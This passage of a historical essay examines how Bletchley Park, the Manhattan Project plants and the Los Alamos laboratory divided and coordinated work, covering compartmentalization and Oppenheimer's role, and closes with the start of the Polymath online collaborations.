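| Army and air force | Hut 6 | Hut 3 |
| Navy | Hut 8 | Hut 4 |

The arrangement stayed basically the same throughout the war, and Sale reports that Welchman later thought it was probably his greatest contribution. The main link between the two huts was the deciphered German text, which an intelligence officer in Hut 3 could use without knowing how anyone had found the crib. This also suited the agency's policy of restricting secrets. Hut 3 still had some influence on the codebreaking. After the first Corncrake messages caused a sensation in Hut 3, senior people at Bletchley pressed Hut 6 to break more, and Hut 6 used intelligence ratings to decide which networks to give bombe time.

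Estimates of staff numbers at the outbreak of war range from a hundred or so (Gandy, *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi*) to about 200 (Smith, 2018, *'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'*). Smith counts 8,955 people at Bletchley Park late in the war, and elsewhere puts the whole agency at over 10,000, about three quarters of them women. Gandy's figure for the end of the war is only about 7,000. Smith's counts for the years in between show how much of the growth went into operating machines.

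| Date | Staff | Wrens |
|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | 674 | – |
| March 1942 | 1,584 | 159 |
| December 1942 | 3,116 | 613 |
| December 1943 | 6,864 | 1,874 |
| Winter 1944–45 | 8,955 | 2,546 |

Each bombe needed about ten operators to keep it running for 24 hours, so 200 bombes required some 2,000 people. Wrens accounted for about a third of the growth in staff after March 1942. The number of women from the air force, many of whom ran communications equipment, rose from 162 to 1,553, accounting for nearly another fifth.

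A shortage of support staff could delay codebreaking. In 1941 four of the leading codebreakers bypassed their superiors and wrote to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, complaining, among other things, that the agency had too few women for essential supporting work. Turing and Welchman had made it possible for thousands of people to contribute, but codebreakers could make little use of a crib without someone free to run the machine.

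### The four-wheel bombe and the Lorenz cipher

In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to the Enigma machines on its U-boats, which multiplied the number of settings by 26. Bletchley needed faster bombes, and designing them was much harder to divide than running them. The physicist C. E. Wynn-Williams worked on an attachment that combined a mechanism for the fourth wheel with an electronic sensor to detect a possible solution. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, took on the sensor and redesigned it, which led to friction with Wynn-Williams. The mechanism kept failing, so Flowers had no working machine to test the sensor on.

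Harold Keen, the chief bombe engineer at the British Tabulating Machine Company, was meanwhile designing a rival four-wheel machine. Flowers eventually borrowed one of Keen's machines, and it broke down during the tests. Welchman said Flowers's team had failed to oil a gear, but Flowers's superior denied any neglect. Both sides sent angry letters until Nigel de Grey, by then second-in-command at Bletchley, ruled that Flowers could continue his tests but only the company's staff could touch its machines.

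Each of the two parts depended on the other, and dividing them between two organizations made the problems harder to settle. Manufacturing a finished design was much easier to expand. American engineers started later, consulted British experts including Turing, and had their own prototypes ready by May 1943. At the end of 1943, 75 of the 95 four-wheel bombes available to Bletchley were American. The codebreakers had already found a way into the four-wheel traffic in December 1942 using the old three-wheel bombes, which made the new machines less urgent.

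The German army used a different machine for its most important teleprinter messages. It was made by the Lorenz company, and nobody at Bletchley had seen one. In August 1941 a German operator made the mistake of sending a long message twice with the same settings and slightly different wording. The codebreaker John Tiltman compared the two versions and recovered both texts, along with about 4,000 characters of the key, the sequence the machine had combined with the text to encipher it.

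Bill Tutte, a young Cambridge mathematician, wrote part of the key out in rows of different lengths and looked for repetitions between one row and the next. At a length of 41 he found a pattern, which suggested that the machine had a wheel with 41 positions. Many people could have tried different row lengths, but before Tutte nobody knew that this was promising. Once he had found the first wheel, his colleagues had a clearer problem to work on and joined in. By early 1942 they had worked out the logical structure of the whole machine, including all twelve wheels.

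Tutte also devised a statistical method for finding the wheel settings of a message, but it required too much counting to do by hand. Flowers and his team at the Post Office built an electronic computer, Colossus, to do the counting. The first took 11 months to build. It had over 1,500 electronic valves and read 5,000 characters a second from punched tape. Bletchley had ten by the end of the war, operated by Wrens. The mathematician Max Newman ran the section that used the machines to find the settings of the first group of wheels. Another section, under Ralph Tester, found the remaining settings largely by hand, using knowledge of German. From January 1944 a joint registry kept track of the tapes and papers for both sections.

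### Factory or common room?

The historian Jon Agar described the Bletchley of 1944 as "an industrialized enterprise", pointing to its detailed division of labour, large staff and use of machines to relieve bottlenecks. In his account of the British civil service, technical specialists persuaded senior officials to mechanize, and Bletchley is one of his main examples.

Grey and Andrew Sturdy, another researcher on organizations, agree that the industrial methods mattered but describe a less uniform place. The machine sections worked like factories, with close supervision and repetitive tasks, while the codebreakers and translators kept much of the freedom of a university common room. Grey writes that these ways of working became "twisted together" as the agency grew.

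Smith accepts much of this but disputes Agar's explanation of the change. The agency had employed a few mathematicians since at least the early 1930s but did not build codebreaking machines until the war. Senior staff resisted the expense of the bombes, and Travis and Birch, who won the argument for the machines, were not scientists. Smith concludes that the agency mechanized with little long-term planning, and only when a crisis left it no alternative.

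But the early mathematicians are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were few of them and Polish codebreakers did not tell the British how they had used a machine to help break Enigma until the summer of 1939. Specialists may have needed both the Polish results and a crisis before anyone would fund their ideas. If so, Agar and Smith each describe part of the cause.

Smith also considers the popular legend that a few eccentric geniuses won the codebreaking war misleading, because it leaves out the outstations, the Y Service and most of the women. He traces it partly to the codebreakers themselves, who believed during the war that intelligence work depended on exceptional brains. Recruiters looked for young men with first-class degrees from Oxford or Cambridge, preferably ones whom a friend of the agency could recommend. Smith quotes Denniston, the head of the agency, expressing reluctance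 even to advertise vacancies at the University of London. Because the agency seldom gave anyone else the chance, the success of these recruits is little evidence of how many other people could have done the work.

### Germany's divided codebreakers

Germany had no single equivalent of Bletchley Park. The armed forces high command, the army, the navy, the air force, the foreign ministry and Hermann Göring's research office each had their own codebreakers, and these organizations often competed for staff and influence. In *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006), the historian R. A. Ratcliff contrasts this arrangement with the British one. Smith reports that Ratcliff attributes Bletchley's success to both its centralization and its production line.

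Hut 6's records show how centralization helped it break Ibis, a network used by the units that launched V-2 rockets. Early in 1945 the hut was making no progress. Then it learned that codebreakers elsewhere had read some of the same units' messages in a simpler cipher. Those messages contained daily lists of launches, and Hut 6 used the format to construct cribs. It broke its first day of Ibis traffic on 12 February and had broken 22 days' traffic by late March. If the two groups had belonged to rival agencies, they might never have compared their messages.

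Still, separate agencies could do well on problems that needed little outside help. The German navy's codebreakers read many of the signals that directed Allied convoys until the British changed the cipher in 1943. Comparing British and German codebreaking can't isolate the effect of centralization, because the two sides attacked different ciphers and American factories built bombes for Bletchley. British intelligence was also not fully centralized, since the Y Service was separate and the huts competed for machines.

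## The Manhattan Project's production plants

At Bletchley Park, a few people worked out how to attack a cipher and thousands operated machines or handled messages. The Manhattan Project divided its work in a similar way on a much larger scale. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up a small part of natural uranium, or plutonium, an artificial element that chemists first identified in 1941. The Army built plants to produce uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington, while scientists at Los Alamos designed the weapons. Leslie Groves, an officer in the Army Corps of Engineers, ran the project from September 1942.

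### Half a million people

At its peak in June 1944, the project had 125,310 employees. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took this figure from a graph in the official history of the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project. The text of the same history gives 120,000. Another of its graphs shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. To estimate how many of these came before the bombs were ready, Wellerstein assumed that contractors replaced about 17 percent of their workers each month, a rate that roughly reproduces the total. He arrived at about 485,000 hires by August 1945, a figure that may count people more than once if they left and came back.

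In an average month, contractors lost 20 percent of the construction workers at Hanford and 17 percent of those at Oak Ridge, but only 6.6 percent of the people who operated the Oak Ridge plants. At 20 percent a month, a contractor has to replace the equivalent of its whole workforce every five months. A building site could absorb newcomers more easily than Brooks's software project, since carpenters and electricians already knew their trades.

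The official history describes a staff that ranged from common labourers to Nobel prize winners, but most of them built or operated the plants. Los Alamos and its related sites are barely visible on Wellerstein's graph, with a couple of thousand people at most. The project needed far fewer chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians than ordinary workers, but they were just as hard to find. The District thought that many scientists demanded unjustified salaries, but it paid those salaries because the project could not succeed without the scientists.

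### Several routes at once

Uranium-235 and the much more common uranium-238 are very hard to separate because they are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about one percent. By 1940 scientists had four separation methods in mind. Plutonium soon offered a fifth route to a bomb, which avoided the need to separate the isotopes. Expert opinion of these routes changed quickly, according to a Department of Energy history. The MAUD Committee in the table was a British group that reported on the feasibility of a bomb in July 1941.

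| Route | Early opinions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | First choice of many scientists, with much of the early funding | No wartime production plant |
| Gaseous diffusion | The MAUD Committee's only choice, but a lower priority by early 1942 | Plant at Oak Ridge |
| Electromagnetic separation | Dismissed by the MAUD Committee, but a possible short cut by March 1942 | Plant at Oak Ridge |
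| Liquid thermal diffusion | Not worth pursuing, according to an American committee in 1940 | Plant at Oak Ridge, after a reassessment in 1944 |
| Plutonium | Dismissed by the MAUD Committee | Plants at Hanford |

Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, divided the research among three scientists at the end of 1941. Harold Urey took gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, Ernest Lawrence took electromagnetic separation and plutonium, and Arthur Compton took chain reactions and the theory of the weapon. Bush coordinated their work and made the final decisions on construction contracts. The research was easy to divide because Urey's group could study diffusion without waiting for Lawrence's results.

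Having several teams reduced the risk of ending up with no bomb material, though it didn't make any one route faster. Suppose each of three routes has an even chance of working in time. A project that backs one route fails half the time. If the routes fail for unrelated reasons, a project that backs all three fails only one time in eight. Trying them in turn would be cheaper but slower, since three routes that each take two years to test could take six years. The real routes shared some risks, such as a shortage of skilled labour, so backing several gave less protection than in this example.

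One drawback of this protection was its expense. *The Manhattan Project*, a general history, puts the project's total spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. But monthly accounts that Stan Norris quoted in a comment on Wellerstein's article show about $1.75 billion spent by August 1945, and about $2.2 billion only by the end of 1946.

The hurry also caused technical trouble. Planners froze the plant designs while research on three unproven processes continued, although they knew later findings would force changes. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they also skipped pilot plants entirely, which led to shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. "Entirely" seems too strong, because the Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists a pilot plant for plutonium at Oak Ridge. But the electromagnetic plant's first large magnets did fail soon after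 they started running. Engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

### Running the uranium plants in series

Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation began as rival ways to make bomb material, so the natural question was which could do the whole job sooner. Liquid thermal diffusion did badly by that standard, but the physicist Philip Abelson continued to work on it for the Navy.

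In the spring of 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion could do the first stage of enrichment. Its output would contain only slightly more uranium-235 than natural uranium, but the electromagnetic plant would produce more if it started with this material. The Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) describes the decision to develop the process at full scale as a reassessment. By the spring of 1945, uranium was passing through the thermal diffusion plant, then the gaseous diffusion plant, and then the electromagnetic plant.

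In Thompson's terms, the plants now had sequential interdependence. The interface between them was simple, because the staff of one plant needed to know only the composition of the uranium they received, not how another plant had produced it. It was harder to decide how far each plant should enrich the uranium before passing it on. That depended on the capacity of all three plants, so the staff of one could not work it out from their own figures.

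No plant's team had planned this combination. Oppenheimer was in a good position to think of it because he needed the final product and had no process of his own to defend. Many people at the plants might also have thought of it if they had been free to compare their results, so his suggestion doesn't show that it took an exceptional person.

### Need to know

The project's rules made such comparisons difficult. Compartmentalization, the practice of telling workers only what their own tasks require, began before Groves arrived. The civilian committee that took over uranium research in June 1940 already required it. Under the Army it spread from the laboratories to nearly everything the project did. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the main purposes were to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the project, to avoid spurring the Germans to speed up their own, and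 to keep the weapon a surprise.

The District's rules allowed each person only the classified information their job required. Managers organized employees into small teams, which could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The District split up blueprints so that nobody could learn much about a plant from one set. It required manufacturers to make and assemble equipment in different places, and told plant managers to divide orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

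Most workers did not know what their plant produced. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*, when Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would work on at Oak Ridge, the interviewer would only say that it was secret. Officials gave the staff of the electromagnetic plant a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. An operator can keep a needle between two marks on a dial without knowing what the machine makes, as long as someone else has worked out where the marks belong. Blanch's computers in New York had filled in their worksheets in much the same way.

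Secrecy made it harder to keep workers because the District could not tell them why their jobs mattered. It also put them under strain. The New Republic's *Inside Oak Ridge, birthplace of the atomic bomb* reports that a psychiatrist at the Oak Ridge hospital said his workload had grown in the period before the bomb was dropped.

Laboratories needed written agreements to exchange information. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer drew one up for Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on plutonium. The two laboratories could exchange only data that would benefit work at both, and only through people named in the agreement. They could not exchange information about production reactors, weapons or schedules. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago. Anyone who needed information that an agreement didn't cover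 had to ask Groves or the district engineer, his deputy in charge of daily operations. But scientists were unlikely to ask for a useful result if they didn't know another laboratory had it.

### Groves and the whole picture

Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that historians have made much of the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos. In his account, Groves understood that the scientists were crucial but saw their work as one of many critical components. Groves had to make sure that sites, contractors, materials, labour and money were available when the research was ready for them. Within weeks of taking over, he picked the chemical company DuPont to build a plutonium plant because he doubted the firm the Army had already chosen.

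Groves could also weigh security against other needs. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still have connections with the Communist Party. Groves had Oppenheimer cleared the following month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". He later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have done so. A security officer, whose job was only to prevent leaks, had little reason to accept the risk.

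Others shared this wide view. Bush, the Secretary of War and a few other senior officials decided policy, and Groves relied on two scientific advisers, the chemist James Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman. Groves was an integrator in that he could bring the parts together and change the plan, but he depended on others to tell him what was technically possible.

### The safety visit to Oak Ridge

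To apply need-to-know rules, someone has to judge what each job requires. According to Richard Feynman in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave decades later, this judgement was dangerously wrong at Oak Ridge. Staff there could not measure the uranium-235 in their samples correctly, even with instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing, and the Army reluctantly let him.

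At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material in the same way, and they saw no reason not to. They did not know that it could start a chain reaction. Army officers had considered the danger but assumed that the plant was safe as long as it never held enough uranium-235 for a bomb. They did not know that a much smaller amount could be dangerous in water.

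Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material the staff could safely keep together. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found that the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed others on the other side of the wall. A wall doesn't necessarily stop neutrons, the particles that sustain a chain reaction. Even if the staff of each room obeyed a limit on the number of boxes, the boxes in the two rooms could still be dangerous together.

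The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining why. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules unless they understood them. He added, using a line Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they did. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

After Feynman's explanation, the staff set up small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plants. A few months later he returned to look at blueprints for a new plant. The engineers had tried to ensure that no single stuck valve could let a dangerous amount of material collect. Feynman wasn't sure whether one symbol was a valve, so he pointed to it and asked what would happen if it stuck, hoping to learn what it meant. Two engineers traced the pipes and told him he had found a flaw. A list of rules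 from Los Alamos could hardly have covered every valve, but engineers who knew the reason for the rules could work out the consequences.

Feynman told the story to entertain, and it makes him look good. Even if every detail is accurate, nobody tested whether the staff could have worked safely with correct rules and no explanation. The original arrangements were unsafe because the officers who decided what the staff needed to know did not understand the physics. The scientists who did had not seen how the plant handled its uranium, so neither group could have recognized the danger without information from the other.

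### The scientists' complaints and the security case

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had caused an eighteen-month delay. He believed it had kept scientists from realizing that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". But Compton had reported to Bush in November 1941 that this was possible, ten months before Groves took over. The delay Szilard described therefore seems to have happened mostly under the earlier civilian rules. Small budgets and cautious committees may also have contributed. The government's first grant for uranium research, in February 1940, was only $6,000.

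Others complained specifically about the Army's rules. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of them. In December 1942 Compton suggested exempting more responsible people from compartmentalization, and in June 1943 Tolman worried that the agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict. British scientists thought compartmentalization made efficient work impossible, and found that the Americans also used it as an excuse to withhold information from them. After the war, the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said this had wasted talent and time.

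Groves thought his policy saved time. He wrote that people should be told everything their work required but no more, and that this kept them from satisfying their curiosity at the project's expense. The policy certainly saved some reading and conversation, which Parnas also hoped to do by shielding programmers. But Groves's argument depends on managers being able to tell in advance which information will be useful, and at Oak Ridge they could not.

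The evidence on security is also mixed. The project's investigators found no espionage by Germany or Japan during the war, which may mean the policy worked or that neither country made a serious attempt. Soviet agents obtained information from the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago, but their most useful sources were at Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss their work more openly. This supports Groves's view that people who know less can give less away. But one of those sources, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, needed much of what he passed on for his work, so he would have had it even under a strict need-to-know rule.

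## The implosion programme at Los Alamos

The physicists who studied the bomb itself, rather than the material for it, at first worked at nine universities and research institutes. John Manley, an experimental physicist, spent the summer of 1942 travelling between these sites to coordinate their measurements and take the results to Oppenheimer in Berkeley. By October the project's leaders had decided to move the work to one laboratory. David Hawkins, an administrator at Los Alamos, wrote in his 1946 history of the laboratory for the Manhattan District that the distances between sites had seriously hampered even the early physics and would have made the weapon engineering impossible. The work had reciprocal interdependence, since physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would keep changing one another's requirements.

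The laboratory grew much larger than Oppenheimer first expected. Thorpe and Shapin (2000) report in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* that he originally guessed as few as six scientists might do the job. Late in 1942 he showed Samuel Allison, a physicist from Chicago, an organization chart for a hundred people. Allison asked where the shipping clerks were, and Oppenheimer replied that the laboratory wasn't going to ship anything. By May 1945 it had just over 2,200 workers.

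### Four divisions

Under the original plan, the physicists would nearly finish their research before anyone began large-scale engineering. In March 1943 Oppenheimer argued for starting the engineering as soon as possible, and in May a review committee appointed by Groves agreed. An early start would save time, but it made each group depend on the other. The engineers would have to design a weapon around measurements that the physicists had not finished, while the physicists needed to know which designs the engineers could build.

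By the summer Oppenheimer had four technical divisions: theoretical physics under Hans Bethe, experimental physics under Robert Bacher, chemistry and metallurgy under Joseph Kennedy, and ordnance (weapon engineering) under William Parsons, a naval officer. Seidel points out in *Here's your damned organization chart* that the research divisions followed traditional academic disciplines. Each division consisted of specialized groups, many with only five to ten people.

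The division heads, Oppenheimer and a few others met as a Governing Board, which passed requirements from one division to another. The Board used the latest nuclear measurements to set specifications for the engineers and chemists, then used the engineers' design data to tell the metallurgists what to make. But in the first eight months its members spent perhaps two thirds of their time on matters such as housing and transport, including a request for one pickup truck.

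Most of the early weapon work was on a bomb that would use a gun, a familiar technology, to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives would squeeze the material inwards. Nobody had done anything like it, and Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist in the ordnance division, was almost alone in thinking it the better method. After he presented his analysis in April 1943, the laboratory began to investigate implosion as a backup in case the gun failed.

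### The end of the plutonium gun

In the summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè's radioactivity group found that reactor-produced plutonium emitted too many neutrons for the gun method, which was too slow for such material. Unless the laboratory could make implosion work, the plutonium from Hanford would be useless in a wartime bomb, and the project would depend on scarce uranium-235.

A single group could make this measurement, but the result affected every division's plans. The engineers had to abandon the plutonium gun. The theorists had to concentrate on how materials move in an explosion, which few of them had any experience with. The chemists had been developing very sensitive tests for impurities in plutonium, but they stopped trying to improve them when the laboratory relaxed its purity standards in August.

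Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within weeks. Atomic Archive's *Reorganizing for the Final Push* dates the change to July 1944, while Hawkins dates it to August. Los Alamos National Laboratory's history page lists the founding documents of two new divisions, which date from 14 August.

| Division in 1943 | After the reorganization |
|---|---|
| Theoretical physics (Bethe) | Continued under Bethe |
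| Experimental physics (Bacher) | Some groups joined G Division under Bacher, and the rest became R Division under Robert Wilson |
| Chemistry and metallurgy (Kennedy) | Continued |
| Ordnance (Parsons) | Some groups joined G Division or X Division, which George Kistiakowsky led, and the rest became O Division under Parsons |

G Division, named for the "gadget", as the laboratory called the bomb, studied implosion and designed the bomb. X Division, named for explosives, developed its explosive parts. Enrico Fermi arrived from Chicago in September to lead another new division, mainly for longer-term research. He and Parsons also became associate directors, with Fermi responsible for research and theory and Parsons for engineering and delivery.

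Hawkins wrote that the early implosion work had stretched the old organization without breaking it. Dividing the work by discipline had suited the gun fairly well, probably because the physicists could specify what it had to do and the engineers knew how to build guns. The two groups could therefore work from a written specification. With implosion, nobody yet knew what to specify. The explosives experts could not tell whether a charge was good enough until someone had measured its effect, and the people measuring it needed charges to test. Bacher's new division combined groups from experimental physics and ordnance, so they could settle more of these questions without going through the Governing Board.

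After the regrouping, several divisions still depended on each other's work. G and X Divisions worked on the same problem and had to share equipment, facilities and sometimes people. O Division was responsible for the final weapon design and for parts made outside the laboratory. If its engineers wanted to change a part to make it easier to manufacture, they had to ask G and X Divisions whether the new version would still meet their needs.

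The theorists and the chemists kept their disciplinary divisions but saw themselves as serving the implosion programme. Bethe's division assigned theoretical groups to particular experimental groups, and the theorists attended those groups' meetings to give advice. Work on the uranium gun, which had turned out to be relatively simple, continued in O Division much as before.

### The Cowpuncher Committee

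By the middle of 1944 the Governing Board had too much to do, so Oppenheimer replaced it with an Administrative Board and a Technical Board. The Technical Board could not keep up with the implosion work either. Its members stopped meeting as more specialized committees took over, though nobody formally dissolved it.

These committees did not always do what their founders had intended. The Intermediate Scheduling Conference, led by Parsons, was supposed to handle both the technical and the administrative side of designing and testing the bomb, but its work became almost entirely administrative. The Technical and Scheduling Conference, led by Allison, was supposed to allocate experiments, workshop time and nuclear material. Its members changed with the subject under discussion, and they ended up mostly solving technical problems.

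In March 1945 Allison, Bacher, Kistiakowsky, Parsons and two senior advisers formed the Cowpuncher Committee to "ride herd" on the implosion programme. Twice a month the committee published a report on the progress of each group's experiments, workshop jobs and parts purchases. According to Thorpe and Shapin, Parsons had pressed Oppenheimer for a committee of "ruthless, brutal people" with the authority to enforce schedules and design decisions. Allison took on the job of holding the groups to their deadlines.

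The same few people sat on many of these bodies. Bacher, Parsons and Kistiakowsky all belonged to the Governing Board, both of its successors, Parsons's scheduling conference and the Cowpuncher Committee. Bacher also sat on a small committee that planned experiments with uranium metal. A division leader who had heard about a problem in one meeting could therefore raise it in the next, which may have helped coordination as much as the formal structure did. Colonel Tyler, who commanded the Army post in 1945, said he had been unable to find an organization chart that meant anything, though the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam noticed that audiences at Los Alamos brightened whenever someone displayed one.

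By April 1945 the laboratory had frozen the design of the implosion bomb, so people could do much of the remaining work separately. Bacher appointed two project engineers, Marshall Holloway and Philip Morrison, to specify one of the main assemblies and obtain its parts. They still had to consult metallurgists, explosives experts and two committees.

### Condon's resignation and the colloquium

Many of the scientists had seen compartmentalization on other war projects and strongly opposed it. Groves compromised by isolating Los Alamos from the outside world and allowing more freedom inside it. He also made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy. Hawkins regarded this as a guarantee that the military would not control what the scientists told one another.

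The compromise did not satisfy Edward Condon, who had come from the Westinghouse Research Laboratories to be Oppenheimer's deputy. Groves had insisted on an industrial scientist for the post because he worried about Oppenheimer's lack of practical experience. Condon resigned on 26 April 1943, mainly because he thought the security rules would keep Los Alamos from working effectively with the project's other sites. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant trying to do the job "with three hands tied behind your back".

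Condon was partly right. The laboratory needed to know when it would receive uranium and plutonium, but during the first summer it got only vague and contradictory estimates. The Governing Board complained that this made scheduling impossible and would cause unnecessary delays, and it asked for a permanent representative at Oak Ridge. In November Groves's organization agreed only to let Oppenheimer visit. Condon's departure also left Oppenheimer with more of the administration. According to Seidel, he never found a real replacement and had to rely on scientists with little administrative experience and administrators with no scientific background.

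A few days after Condon resigned, Bethe proposed a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff would hear about work throughout the laboratory. Edward Teller, one of Bethe's theorists, organized the meetings. Oppenheimer reviewed the whole programme at the first one, and Groves told him this was disturbing. Oppenheimer argued that the colloquium helped efficiency and morale, and even security, since people who understood the work would see why they had to keep it secret.

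Groves let the meetings continue with restrictions. Speakers could not discuss production schedules or most work at other sites, and only people with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend. The attendance rule excluded most of the civilian technicians and most of the soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically trained men that made up about half the laboratory's workforce by May 1945. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes Oppenheimer's written policy of June 1943 as a middle ground between the scientists' wishes and Groves's rules.

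Two veterans remembered the colloquium as a way to get help. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Haskell Sheinberg recalls that speakers ended by listing their major problems and asking who could help, and Ben Diven says people with no connection to a group often had important ideas. Neither gives an example. Hawkins, who wrote much closer to the events, thought the colloquium did less to inform people than to maintain a sense of common effort. Groves later said the same in almost identical words, and may have taken the judgement from Hawkins.

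As the laboratory grew, open discussion could not keep everyone informed, because specialization had begun to separate the groups independently of the security rules. In November 1943 Oppenheimer warned the Governing Board that the laboratory had become so complicated that relations between the divisions were a problem. The same month the laboratory set up a committee to handle communication with the project's other sites, and by January its members were also dealing with "internal liaison".

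### What outsiders supplied

The best-documented case of outside help concerns hydrodynamics, the study of how fluids move. Los Alamos had hired mainly nuclear physicists, who had little experience of the subject, and Hawkins judged that their work on implosion was too formal and mathematical as a result. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor, who visited as a consultant, explained that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable. When someone turns a glass of water upside down, for example, the air pressure below is strong enough to hold the water up, but the surface breaks apart and the water falls out. Several groups used Taylor's principle to interpret their experiments. Hawkins wrote that, apart from the contributions of another consultant, the American mathematician John von Neumann, most of the simple ideas that gave the staff a real understanding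 of the subject came from discussions with Taylor.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had taught many of the scientists at Los Alamos, first visited in December 1943. The staff had been so busy with small practical problems that they had neglected the study of fission itself, which made it hard to predict some important effects. Bohr's interest led to new experiments and calculations that settled many of the open questions. The resident physicists already had the knowledge to do this work, but nobody had made it a priority.

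Other outsiders, the British scientists led by James Chadwick, stayed. Nineteen of them joined existing groups in nearly every division, where their knowledge of explosives, electronics or nuclear physics was available to the people who needed it. Chadwick could instead have kept them together as a separate team working on problems he chose.

### What the laboratory could share out

Much of the daily work could be divided. Different groups used different instruments to measure nuclear properties, and G Division studied implosion by five methods. In July 1945 X Division had 16 groups and about a fifth of the laboratory's workforce. Many of its staff, including a large number of soldiers, cast explosives and fired test charges at outlying sites. Someone who fired a charge had to follow a procedure and record the result, but didn't need to know how the measurement would affect the design. Oppenheimer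 assigned the first full test of the bomb, in July 1945, to a separate project with staff from every technical division.

Some research could be done outside Los Alamos. The laboratory was short of space and staff, so it paid a professor at Ohio State University to study the properties of liquid hydrogen for a possible later weapon. He could work remotely because his results were useful whatever the engineers decided about the current bomb.

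Small groups decided which experiments came first, largely because everyone wanted the same scarce material and workshop time. Bacher, Fermi and Wilson planned all the experiments with uranium metal, since using a piece for one experiment could delay another. Other three-person committees handled the purchase of detonators and advised on a component of the implosion bomb. The Governing Board, which chose between the divisions' competing claims on people and equipment, decided to give implosion priority.

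### How much to credit Oppenheimer

In his preface, Hawkins gave Oppenheimer "a large share of the credit" for the unity of purpose at Los Alamos. Hawkins was hardly a neutral judge, since he was a philosopher from Oppenheimer's university, had worked in his administration, and was writing the official account of a success he had been part of. When the laboratory distributed the history in 1961, it added a note that nobody had verified its accuracy. Hawkins himself said that he had left out many matters of personality, which would have been useful evidence about a director. But he did admit some of the laboratory's faults, for instance that leaving so much administration to scientists had made it less efficient.

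Others praised Oppenheimer just as strongly. Bethe said that nobody else at the laboratory knew nearly as much about everything going on there. Even Teller, who testified against Oppenheimer at a security hearing in 1954, called him probably the best laboratory director he had ever seen. But Thorpe and Shapin found that such praise came mainly from physicists and that even the physicists did not all agree. Neddermeyer thought Oppenheimer an intellectual snob. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised the laboratory and admired Oppenheimer, later wrote that not everybody had shared his own exalted mood.

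Other people also deserve some of the credit for open discussion. Bethe proposed the colloquium, which the physicist Victor Weisskopf attributed to Oppenheimer's insistence. Oppenheimer did defend it against Groves. He had at first agreed that the leading scientists should become Army officers, but Rabi and Bacher refused to take part on those terms because they thought people would not feel free to criticize a superior officer. Their refusal persuaded Oppenheimer to ask for a civilian laboratory, and Groves gave way. Later, Allison and the division leaders enforced the schedules, which allowed Oppenheimer to keep his reputation for leading by consensus.

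The more specific accounts describe Oppenheimer as an integrator. Hawkins recalled that when a disagreement began in the Governing Board, he would listen patiently and then summarize the arguments in a way that left nothing to disagree about. In another story, Oppenheimer joined a group of metallurgists who could not decide what kind of container to use for melting plutonium. He summed up their discussion so clearly that the answer was obvious, although he had not supplied it himself.

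In the summer of 1943 Oppenheimer told Bacher that he could not go on as director. Bacher answered that he had to, because no one else could do the job. Yet few of Oppenheimer's colleagues had expected him to do it well. Rabi had considered him the most unlikely choice imaginable, and Groves had appointed him only after failing to find anyone better. Since they misjudged Oppenheimer so badly, they may also have misjudged people who never got the chance to lead.

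## The Polymath experiments in open mathematical discussion

On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard mathematical problem by posting comments that anyone could read and answer. The Los Alamos colloquium, by contrast, was open only to people with scientific training, and some subjects were off limits even to them. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) quotes the *Nature* article in which Gowers and Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, later described the experiment. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in a later project, misdates Gowers's post to January 2007.

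### Gowers's proposal

The day before Gowers's post, Nielsen had published a talk predicting that the internet would allow much larger scientific collaborations. Gowers knew that many people could already share certain kinds of mathematical work. Thousands of home computers search for new prime numbers, for example, each testing numbers independently of the others. He was more interested in problems that do not naturally split into many subtasks. Mathematicians usually worked on these alone or with one or two colleagues, and he wondered whether that was the best number.

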